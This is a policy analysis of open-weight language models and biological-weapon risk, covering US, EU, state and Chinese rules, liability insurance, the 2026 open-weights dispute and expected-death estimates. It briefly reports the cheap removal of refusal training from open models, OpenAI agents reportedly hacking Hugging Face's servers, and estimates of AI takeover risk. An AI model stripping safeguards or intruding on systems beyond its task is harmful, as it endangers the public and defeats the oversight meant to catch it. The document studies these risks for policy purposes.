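No public evidence ties a published training method, evaluation result or description of training data to biological misuse. McCaslin and colleagues say only that details of evaluations could help malicious users. The five cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved scientists getting access to a model, and Anthropic didn't attribute any of them to something a developer had published about how a model works.

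The lack of evidence linking published methods to attacks is only mildly reassuring, because such a link would be hard to detect. Nobody keeps a record of who reads a paper and why. If a published method helped a company train a better open-weight model, and an attacker then used that model, investigators would probably attribute the attack to the model rather than the method. It therefore remains plausible that publishing methods adds to the risk by improving open-weight models, but nobody has measured this effect.

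Published methods also become cheaper to use. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said he could train a model as good as GPT-2 for about $73, according to gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026). GPT-2 cost OpenAI $43,000 to train in 2019, nearly 600 times as much. If the cost of reproducing R1 and its base model fell at the same rate, it would drop from about $6.3 million to about $11,000 by 2032. But a lone attacker would have little reason to spend even that, because R1's weights are already free to download and better open-weight models have since appeared.

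## How governments treat released weights

As of December 2026, the United States, the European Union and China do not require developers to get permission before publishing a language model's weights. Their rules differ in what the developer must do before release and in who is responsible once someone else has modified the model. The second difference is important for biosecurity because the dangerous version of an open-weight model is usually one that an outsider has modified.

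### Why the US chose monitoring in 2024

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a review of powerful models with widely available weights. NTIA carried out the review, received 332 public comments, and reported in July 2024. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considers three options: restricting the weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA recommended the second option.

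NTIA's *Recommendations* says there wasn't enough evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate or that they never would be. NTIA also thought a ban would make it harder to gather better evidence, because researchers and regulators learn about open models by studying them. On biology, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) stated that no model at the time, open or closed, gave uplift over information on the internet. That was a fair reading of the evidence in mid-2024. It would be hard to defend now for written tasks, where later trials found large gains, though the 2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit for hands-on laboratory work.

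NTIA also set out how the government should decide whether to start restricting weights. For each specific risk, the government should choose early warning signs, set a threshold for each, and prepare possible responses. If a threshold is crossed and the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits, the government could restrict access. Restrictions could range from letting the public use a model only through a hosted service to keeping it from the public altogether. The government could also require sites that distribute models to remove restricted weights. NTIA suggested that the Export Administration Act might provide the legal authority, but didn't examine the question in detail. It also wanted the government to consider measures that don't restrict the weights, such as controls on physical materials and on hazardous datasets.

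Timing is the main difficulty with this plan. Restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open model, so NTIA wanted the government to track what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability appearing in closed models and appearing in open ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that put this lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch's May 2026 figure was about four months. Few governments can notice a new danger, agree on a response and pass a law that quickly, so the thresholds would have to be ready in advance.

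NTIA admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor and respond to many of these risks. CAISI has since taken on some of the work, but it didn't check the accuracy of GLM-5.2's answers on sensitive biology. That accuracy is one of the most important measurements an official would need to apply NTIA's test.

### American policy since 2025

According to the newsletter Interconnects, President Biden's order on AI required testing before release for models, including open ones, whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published that July, has a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI" and leaves the decision to release a model to its developer.

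The administration's reason was largely geopolitical. It argued in the plan that open models could become global standards in business and research, and therefore have "geostrategic value" (FedScoop, 2025). Some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the US shared, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025).

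AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in a database of AI policy documents, lists national security assessments and biosecurity measures among the plan's priorities. One measure would require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The administration thus encouraged the spread of weights while trying to keep attackers from getting the materials they need. This approach is coherent, but it depends on good screening.

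In June 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Biological abilities don't affect that decision, so a model that is excellent at virology could still fall outside the framework. The order also states that its section on the framework doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or clearance for the "publication, release, or distribution" of models.

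Three unnamed people familiar with the White House's AI vetting framework said it would exempt open-weight models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the reported exemption as covering open-weight models made by American companies. If the reports are right, the government tests closed models, whose developers can still correct a mistake after release, but not open ones, whose developers can't. The argument for the exemption is that open models were less capable, so testing the best closed models shows in advance what open ones will be able to do. NTIA made the same argument in 2024, but it also wanted criteria for testing open models before release.

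Outsiders can't check the exemption. The White House finalised the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished in mid-October and that nobody outside could say which models it covered.

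Under the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, signatories are expected to monitor their models for biological and chemical dangers during training and deployment, and to hire an outside auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Signatories include Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, which have all published the weights of some models and can monitor those models only during training. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in early December the signatories agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

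Congress may yet pass something stricter. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on advanced models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The software industry is lobbying to preserve access to open weights. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance stressed benefits such as lower costs across many industries.

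### The European Union's exemption and its limits

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever they are based. Article 53 gives these developers four basic duties: to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer is exempt from the first two if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use.

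Many models that people call open source don't qualify under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025. The guidelines exclude, for example, models whose licences forbid commercial use and models that a developer charges for.

The exemption also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger posed by the most capable general-purpose models. Publishing a model's weights may make up for missing documentation, because outsiders can examine the model themselves, but it doesn't make the model less capable of helping with a pathogen.

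Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as carrying systemic risk, after considering factors such as its test results, size and number of users.

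This second route may matter more than the first for open weights. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active weight per token. DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, uses 37 billion of its weights at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the threshold. The same calculation gives about 3 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 and nearly 4 × 10²⁵ for Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above the threshold. These estimates leave out later reinforcement learning, but they suggest that efficient training can keep a capable open model under the threshold. NTIA had seen a similar problem with counting weights. Meta's Llama 3 8B had too few weights to meet the definition in Biden's order, yet it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

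Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Its safety chapter lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together as one of four categories that every signatory must examine. For biology, a developer must assess whether its model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or increases the harm they could do. It must decide beforehand how much risk it will accept, and its testers must try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would. For open weights, this implies a test roughly like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss.

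Mistral reportedly committed to the Code, according to Özcan and colleagues. Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before 2 August 2025, including the original DeepSeek R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

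### Reducing risk when nobody can recall the weights

The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order can be effective for a hosted model, but neither an order nor a fine can undo the release of an open-weight one. A fine might still deter future releases.

Developers therefore have to do nearly everything the duty requires before publication. Özcan and colleagues read the Code this way, noting that it directs developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on the model.

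The Code also requires safeguards to be robust enough under attack, including fine-tuning. If regulators read this strictly, refusal training can't satisfy it for an open model, because users can easily remove that training. A developer would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, either because it is too weak or because filtering worked. A looser reading would accept safeguards that are somewhat harder to remove, but it would require little of developers on biological risk. The strict reading seems more faithful to the rule's purpose. It would also mean that an open model with serious biological capability could not lawfully stay on the European market, although the Act doesn't ban open weights by name.

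European rules only partly cover people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing Llama 2's refusals cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as training it. Someone who does this takes on no developer's duties under the Act, so the original developer has to anticipate what such people will do.

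### California, New York and the modified copy

California came closest to making the original developer responsible for modified copies when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It forbade developers to release such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon.

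The bill required the original developer of a covered model to take reasonable care that neither the model nor modified versions of it created an unreasonable risk. Someone who fine-tuned the model became its new developer, and took on this responsibility, only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. Neither the $200 removal of Llama 2's refusals nor a fine-tuning effort of the size OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss would have shifted responsibility to the person who did it.

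Two other provisions of SB 1047 softened this. The bill required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but only the copies they controlled. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. That exclusion wrote the idea of marginal risk into the bill, and a court applying it would have faced the same argument that arose over the 2023 hackathon.

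Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, and that it might give the public false reassurance when smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. DeepSeek's low training costs made this objection look stronger a few months later, though it was as much an argument for a different threshold as for having no law.

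He signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later, and it took effect in January 2026. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but mainly requires disclosure. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with biological weapons. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. A company that follows its own published framework can release any weights it chooses. The law has no equivalent of SB 1047's rule on modified copies.

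New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

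Disclosure has some value for biosecurity. A company that publishes a framework and then releases weights in breach of it risks a penalty and considerable embarrassment. But incident reports will rarely help with open weights, because the developer seldom learns of misuse. By the estimates above, training DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 also took only about a thirtieth of the computing power that would bring them under either state's law.

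Congress could override both laws. In June 2026, legislators from both parties circulated a draft that would temporarily block certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

### China's guidance

China's main binding rules, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Özcan and colleagues note that they cover both open and closed models but focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to testing for unexpected abilities. Whoever offers the service is responsible, so a company that publishes weights for foreigners to download, without offering a service to the Chinese public, has few obligations under these rules.

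Newer guidance puts more emphasis on catastrophic misuse. Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee released in September 2025, lists the spread of knowledge about biological and other weapons among the risks of AI. It also warns that open-source models can pass their flaws on to systems built from them. But the framework isn't binding, and it doesn't set a level of biological capability above which a company should keep its weights private.

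The table compares the main rules with the liability proposal described below.

| Rule | What it requires before release | Who is responsible for a modified copy | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Nothing compulsory | No rule | Framework finalised in August |
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | Testing and reduction of risks | Original developer, unless the modifier uses over a third as much computing power | Enforceable since August 2026 |
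| SB 1047 | Reasonable care, and no release at unreasonable risk | Original developer, unless the modifier uses at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spends over $10 million | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | Published report, plus a framework for large companies | No specific rule | In force |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | No specific rule | In force from January 2027 |
| China's Interim Measures | Duties for public services, not for publishing weights | Whoever offers the service in China | In force |
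| Liability proposal | Insurance | Original developer, for catastrophes | Not adopted |

### Catastrophe liability and compulsory insurance

Gopal and colleagues proposed a different approach alongside their 2023 hackathon. They expected that if a terrorist caused a pandemic with help from an uncensored model, the law would hold the unknown person who had removed the safeguards liable, rather than the company that had published the weights. They thought this unreasonable once it was clear how easily anyone could remove them.

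Their model was nuclear power, where the owner of a plant is liable for the damage it causes whether or not the owner was at fault. They proposed a milder version for frontier AI:

1. Legislators define a catastrophe by deaths, economic damage or both, perhaps as a fraction of the toll of COVID-19.
2. A developer whose weights get out is liable for damage above that threshold, whoever carried out the attack and whether the model contributed directly or indirectly.
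3. The catastrophe has to have been foreseeable, which requires evidence that the risk was known.
4. Developers must carry insurance for this liability, with severe criminal penalties for going without.
5. Legislators may cap the total, as the US Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear accidents.

The liability would apply only when weights spread, whether through deliberate publication, accidental release, leaks by employees or theft by outsiders. A company that hosts its model would therefore still be liable if it failed to guard the weights, but not for harm caused by a terrorist who used the hosted model.

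This scheme relies mainly on insurance. An insurer that might have to pay for a pandemic has a reason to find out how dangerous a model is, and would charge less when a thorough evaluation had reduced its uncertainty. Developers would then hire the best evaluators they could, without legislators having to specify a test. This incentive is attractive because few developers of open models now run tests suited to open weights. A model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing to insure. Insurance also puts a price on the risk before release, when the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

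European law is moving slightly in this direction. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes producers strictly liable for defective software sold after 9 December 2026. But it excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and it treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the producer's control as the new producer. The second rule resembles the arrangement Gopal and colleagues objected to. In the US, the business group Leadership Now Project has called for AI liability rules, according to Lau and colleagues. However, no government seems to have adopted the nuclear model for AI.

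### Would it work?

If liability requires evidence that the developer knew of the risk, a developer that never tests its model for biological risk has less evidence against it than one that tests thoroughly. Compulsory insurance offsets this, because an insurer would charge more for an untested model. A court could also ask what a competent developer should have known, which by now would include a good deal about virology scores and the removal of refusals. A foreseeability requirement seems workable if courts apply that standard.

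Causation is harder to prove. Investigators might not identify the attacker. Even if they do, they might find three models on the attacker's computer, one of them a blend of two companies' weights, along with textbooks and a search history. Gopal and colleagues would allow liability for indirect contributions, which makes a claim easier to bring but doesn't settle each developer's share of the damages. Each developer could also argue that the attacker would have used another company's model instead. In a similar case in 1980, California's supreme court let people who had been harmed by a drug, but couldn't tell which company had made it, claim damages from several manufacturers in proportion to their market share. Download counts might serve as a rough measure of market share for models.

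The price of the insurance would depend heavily on the liability cap. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that gpt-oss would cause about 2,000 additional deaths in expectation. At $10 million per death, which is in the range US agencies use to value preventing one, the expected damage is $20 billion. A premium that large would end the release of models like gpt-oss, because no company would pay it to give a model away. With liability capped at $16 billion, roughly what American nuclear operators' insurance pool provides, the expected payout would fall to $3.2 million if the whole risk came from a 1 in 5,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. A premium near that amount would be a minor expense for OpenAI, but the insurance would cover only a tiny part of the harm.

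Nobody knows the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic either. Righetti's 90% range ran from 0.15% to 13%, so two careful insurers could quote prices nearly 90 times apart. Nuclear insurers can at least draw on decades of operating records. Some insurers might refuse to offer cover at any price, and if they all did, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban.

A developer that publishes weights also captures only a small part of the benefit, because most of it goes to hospitals, universities and start-ups that pay the developer nothing. The owner of a nuclear plant, by contrast, can pay its insurance premiums from electricity sales. If the developer bears all the catastrophic risk, it will hold back some models whose benefits exceed their dangers. A government could correct this by subsidizing safe open models, but it would then have to judge which models are safe, which the scheme was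 meant to leave to insurers.

Foreign developers are probably the largest practical gap in an insurance requirement. An American court could order DeepSeek or Moonshot to pay, but would struggle to collect from a company with few American assets, and American criminal penalties for lacking insurance would have little effect on it. Legislators could make sites such as Hugging Face refuse uninsured models, which would reduce casual downloads, but a determined attacker would get the files from a mirror abroad. NTIA said in 2024 that the effectiveness of restrictions on weights depends in significant part on other countries adopting similar ones. If they don't, the insurance requirement might mostly change which country's models people download.

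The compulsory insurance proposal is aimed at frontier models, so a university that trains a modest model with no useful knowledge of virology should pay almost nothing for coverage. It might still need an evaluation to prove that the model lacks this knowledge, and good biology tests are expensive. The burden would fall hardest on a small company with a capable model, which couldn't absorb a large premium the way Google could. But that company also couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic, so without compulsory insurance, victims couldn't collect what it owed them.

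## The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Within days of the launch, reports appeared that the Trump administration might restrict Chinese models. According to Lawfare, the ideas included issuing an executive order to make US companies liable for hosting such models, and putting Moonshot on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would impose licence requirements on its imports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". American AI companies began arguing publicly about whether the government should restrict open weights.

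### The July letter and Amodei's reply

Opponents of restriction published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both offer mostly closed models. PPC Land, a trade publication, put the total at 77 by 27 July. It passed 270 by 3 August, but Anthropic did not sign.

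Most of the letter is about economics. Its signatories say open weights let start-ups, hospitals and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from being locked into a single supplier. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools.

They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside teams can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

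The US government had demonstrated this last problem a few weeks earlier. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Nobody could now disable Kimi K3 for all its users. That is a good reason for hospitals to prefer open models and for officials worried about pandemics to fear them.

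The letter doesn't mention biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, brought it up when he replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build stronger models than the US has, a risk that hardly depends on who can download them. His second concern is the misuse of models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks that open weights may add to this risk, but that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not reduce it, because a rule for legitimate businesses is unlikely to affect terrorists.

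He proposed three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from universities, would be exempt. He wanted to use tests to determine whether an open model is too risky. He also mentioned modular training, which lets a developer delete a model's knowledge of a subject, as a promising way to make open models safer.

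Amodei disputes the claims that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers, though he argues only that the opposite is at least as likely. The signatories made weaker claims than the ones he disputes. They wrote that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety, and that defenders need comparable models.

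The two sides are closer than the publicity suggested, since both oppose a blanket ban and want targeted legal measures against unlawful copying of closed models. They differ most on timing. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which could mean waiting for misuse to happen, while Amodei wants developers to look for the danger before they release the weights. His approach makes more sense for biology because nobody can recall published weights after the first serious misuse.

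The companies involved have commercial interests in the dispute. Anthropic competes with cheap open models, Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft rents out computing power. But EleutherAI, some of whose researchers worked on the data-filtering study *Deep Ignorance*, also signed the letter, so an organization can support open weights and still take biological risk seriously.

### Defenders in software and in biology

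A July 2026 incident supports the letter's argument about defenders. After OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers, the company tried to investigate with closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards misclassified the reverse engineering as an attempted exploit and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models, according to CBS News. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, a later argument against restriction, cites the same incident but wrongly names Claude as the attacker.

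Biologists can run into similar trouble. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to answer nearly a quarter of SecureBio's harmless questions. Axios reports that Anthropic doesn't offer general access to its most capable model for protein design and other research biology. A vaccine researcher without special permission might therefore get more help from a somewhat weaker open model.

But defenders are easier to identify in biology than in cybersecurity. Almost every organisation has a computer network to defend, and no developer could vet them all. Far fewer companies, universities and health agencies produce vaccines and drugs, so a developer could vet them and give them a hosted model with fewer restrictions. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra points out that scientists already use human genome data under managed access, which protects privacy without preventing research.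 If managed access works well for AI models, these defenders gain little from published weights. The letter's argument is stronger if access is slow or limited to famous institutions.

The comparison with open-source software also fails when a flaw needs repair. If someone finds that a published model will help with a biological weapon, the developer can fix the next version, but anyone who wants that help will keep the old one.

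Biological countermeasures are also slow. Amodei gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that developed and distributed Covid-19 vaccines, and says this kind of defence would take multiple years even in the best case. The first Covid-19 vaccines came within a year. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, Moderna designed its vaccine within days, and regulators authorised the first vaccines tested in large trials that December. But most people in the poorest countries were still unvaccinated at the end of 2021. Testing, manufacturing and delivery took nearly all of that time, so even a model that was excellent at designing vaccines would have saved very little of it.

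Delay is extremely costly early in an uncontrolled outbreak. If cases double every week, there are about 1,000 times as many after ten weeks.

*Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of work by a RAND team, reports that biology currently favours the attacker. Defenders' one advantage is better access to tools and knowledge. They have more money and better laboratories, while attackers have to work in secret. Publishing weights reduces this advantage by giving both sides the same model, though it doesn't give an attacker a laboratory.

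Some biological defences, such as masks and better ventilation, are much faster than vaccines. They work against new viruses, and health agencies can prepare them in advance, but they don't require open weights. Openness probably helps biological defenders somewhat, but the experience of software security is a poor reason to expect that help to offset what attackers gain.

### Putting a number on the risk

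Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later guessed how many deaths gpt-oss might cause, made a more general estimate in mid-2025. Anthropic had just said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 could give serious help with biological weapons. Greenblatt compared a world where developers published the weights of models that could give amateurs significant help with one where nobody published such models and hosted ones had good safeguards.

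He estimated about 100,000 extra deaths a year in expectation, with a lot of uncertainty. Most of this comes from a small chance of something like Covid-19, which killed around 30 million people. He thought these models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. Taking exactly 0.1:

expected extra deaths = added yearly chance × deaths if it happens = 0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 a year

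Covid-sized pandemics alone would produce 100,000 only if the added chance were about 0.33 percentage points. Greenblatt doesn't break down the difference, but he stresses that the worst pandemics account for much of the average and that one attack might inspire others.

The table shows how the results change under different assumptions. The row based on Righetti's figures covers help from any AI, not just open weights.

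| Assumption | Added yearly chance (percentage points) | Deaths if it happens | Expected extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 30 million | 30,000 |
| Higher chance, to match Greenblatt's total | 0.33 | 30 million | 100,000 |
| A tenth of the chance | 0.01 | 30 million | 3,000 |
| Only Covid-19's officially reported deaths | 0.1 | 7 million | 7,000 |
| The toll of the 1918 pandemic | 0.1 | 50 million | 50,000 |
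| Righetti's central estimates | 0.85 | 1.4 million | 12,000 |

Multiplying the lowest chance by the 7 million toll gives 700 deaths a year, and multiplying 0.33 points by the 1918 toll gives 165,000. Righetti thought an epidemic was much more likely than Greenblatt's 0.1 points suggests, but much less deadly on average, and his total falls in between.

The added chance is the hardest number to defend. It would be 0.1 percentage points if there were one serious attempt a year and the model raised the odds of success by 1 in 1,000, or if there were ten attempts a year and the model raised the odds of each by 1 in 10,000. Nobody has measured how many attempts there would be or how much the model would raise their odds. One critic pointed out that terrorists already ignore many cheap ways of killing large numbers of people, which suggests that very few of them want to maximise deaths. Greenblatt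 agreed that potential bioterrorists are rare, but he didn't think anyone could be confident that there would be no slightly competent attempts, and a few would be enough to produce a probability this low. Another reader thought 0.1 points was too low. Greenblatt also worried that a widely reported early attack could make the idea popular, as has happened with mass shootings in the US, and greatly increase the number of attempts.

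His estimate also depends on his baseline, in which hosted models have good safeguards. SecureBio has since found that some hosted models answer most dangerous questions, so some of the 30,000 deaths might happen even if nobody published any weights. If a comparable model is already available for download, a new release adds only a small part of the total.

Greenblatt valued each death at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the cost of 100,000 deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, or roughly 0.1% to 1% of the world's output. He doubted that publishing a model's weights instead of hosting it is worth that much in ordinary economic terms.

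A different risk, that AI systems eventually take control from humans, changed his conclusion. He put the chance of this at roughly 30%, and expected perhaps 20% of people to die from this and other AI-related causes. He thought open weights reduce the risk of takeover a little, because safety researchers outside the large companies can retrain open models and study how they work, and because the public learns what AI can do. He thought the benefits of publishing probably outweigh the deaths it would cause.

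The arithmetic depends almost entirely on those beliefs about AI takeover. Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. To offset 100,000 deaths, a year of publishing such models has to lower that total by only 1 part in 16,000. For someone who expects AI to kill 0.1% of people, the total is 8 million, and publishing has to lower it by 1 part in 80, which is much harder to believe.

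The research benefit is also disputed. One critic found little sign that outside safety researchers used DeepSeek's full-size models, and thought they mostly worked with models of 8 to 32 billion weights. If so, developers could publish small models, which are cheaper to filter for virology, and keep the large ones private. Greenblatt replied that researchers use models with 70 billion weights and would probably move to larger ones. He accepted that open weights would matter much less if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models.

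He called the harm "a large tax in blood" and declined to campaign for publication. He also thought people who worry mainly about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against publishing models at this level of capability. He would change his mind about models that greatly speed up AI research or can survive and copy themselves without human help, and probably about models that speed up research into new biological weapons. For less capable models too, he wanted companies to test properly, filter virology out of the training data and press for better DNA screening.

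### Restrictions aimed at unsafe open models

However many deaths open weights are expected to cause, a restriction is worthwhile only if it prevents some of them. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. These models would remain available under rules that apply only to American developers.

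Kim (2026), in *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, starts from this problem and sorts possible US measures into four broad classes. All except the one she calls "Level 4" would apply only if the US government concluded that open-weight models pose an unacceptable risk, for example after standardised tests of dangerous capabilities. Ideally, she writes, safeguards for open models would become robust enough that none of these measures would be needed.

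Kim's evidence that the danger is close is weaker than her framework. She cites a January 2026 raid by police and the FBI on an illegal laboratory in a Las Vegas house. It was connected to one that officials had discovered three years earlier in Reedley, California, with thousands of vials of biological material, including possible pathogens. Officials had known about possible Las Vegas connections since 2023 but found the laboratory there only after a separate tip. The case is alarming, but it shows poor oversight of laboratories, and Kim doesn't say that anyone there used AI.

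Making restrictions conditional is still sensible. It addresses part of the letter's complaint, since a restriction that follows a failed test is hard to call premature. But the government would have to decide in advance what counts as failure, and it would need measures that still have some effect after the weights are public.

Several of the measures under discussion in Washington would achieve little at that point. Licence requirements on Moonshot's imports and Amodei's controls on chips might slow the company's next model, but Kimi K3 would remain available. Liability for American companies that host Chinese models would make those models less convenient to use, but it might also drive some users away from hosting companies, which can monitor them, to running the weights themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b, so many people would struggle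 to run it without a hosting service. Liability could therefore stop some lone attackers, but a well-funded group would rent or buy the hardware.

Other proposals try to influence developers before they publish their models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests requiring any model sold in the US, whether Chinese or American, to pass tests for risks including biological weapons. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) proposes testing, standards and restrictions for Chinese models. Özcan and colleagues propose that how openly a model is released should depend on how safe its developer has shown it to be. These proposals could work on a company that wants American business customers, but they would work less well on one that is happy to give its model away.

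The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American companies the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. The paper argues that such models can be good enough to beat Chinese ones and still be safe to publish, though it concedes that the range of capability that meets both conditions is narrow. Hedlin also wants the US to make safer open models a national priority.

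Safer American models would benefit most users, but they wouldn't directly hinder an attacker, who can choose the most permissive model available. They could reduce the risk indirectly if they took so much business from unsafe models that fewer companies developed such models.

The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, opposes compulsory testing, which he called "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. He objects that models would wait in long queues for approval, and that China wouldn't adopt the same constraints (Fortune, 2026). The queues would be manageable if only a few very capable models needed testing. The objection about China is more serious, because an attacker needs only one unsafe open model, from any country. Amodei concedes that testing has to be global to be effective, but he thinks China might agree to limited cooperation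 against AI-enabled biological weapons, since a pandemic would harm China too.

The US is currently in a weak position to ask for this because its own voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues for including them.

In contrast to the supporters of testing, the Cato Institute piece argues that restrictions on open models are currently a greater danger than the models themselves, mainly because they would harm innovation and liberty. It cites a January 2026 study in which open models reached over 90% of closed models' capabilities. That benefits customers, but it is also a reason to worry more about biosecurity, and the piece doesn't discuss biological weapons.

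### RAND's nine defences

RAND (2026) published a plan in August for when no single safeguard is reliable. Guerra and her colleagues chose nine measures that hinder an attacker at different points, so that someone who gets past one may still fail at another. They match the measures to the attacker. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with few resources, but a well-funded group or a state can work around such barriers, so the aim against them is to make an attack take more resources or to raise the odds of getting caught.

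The table sorts the nine into RAND's groups and assesses how well each would work after a capable model's weights are public.

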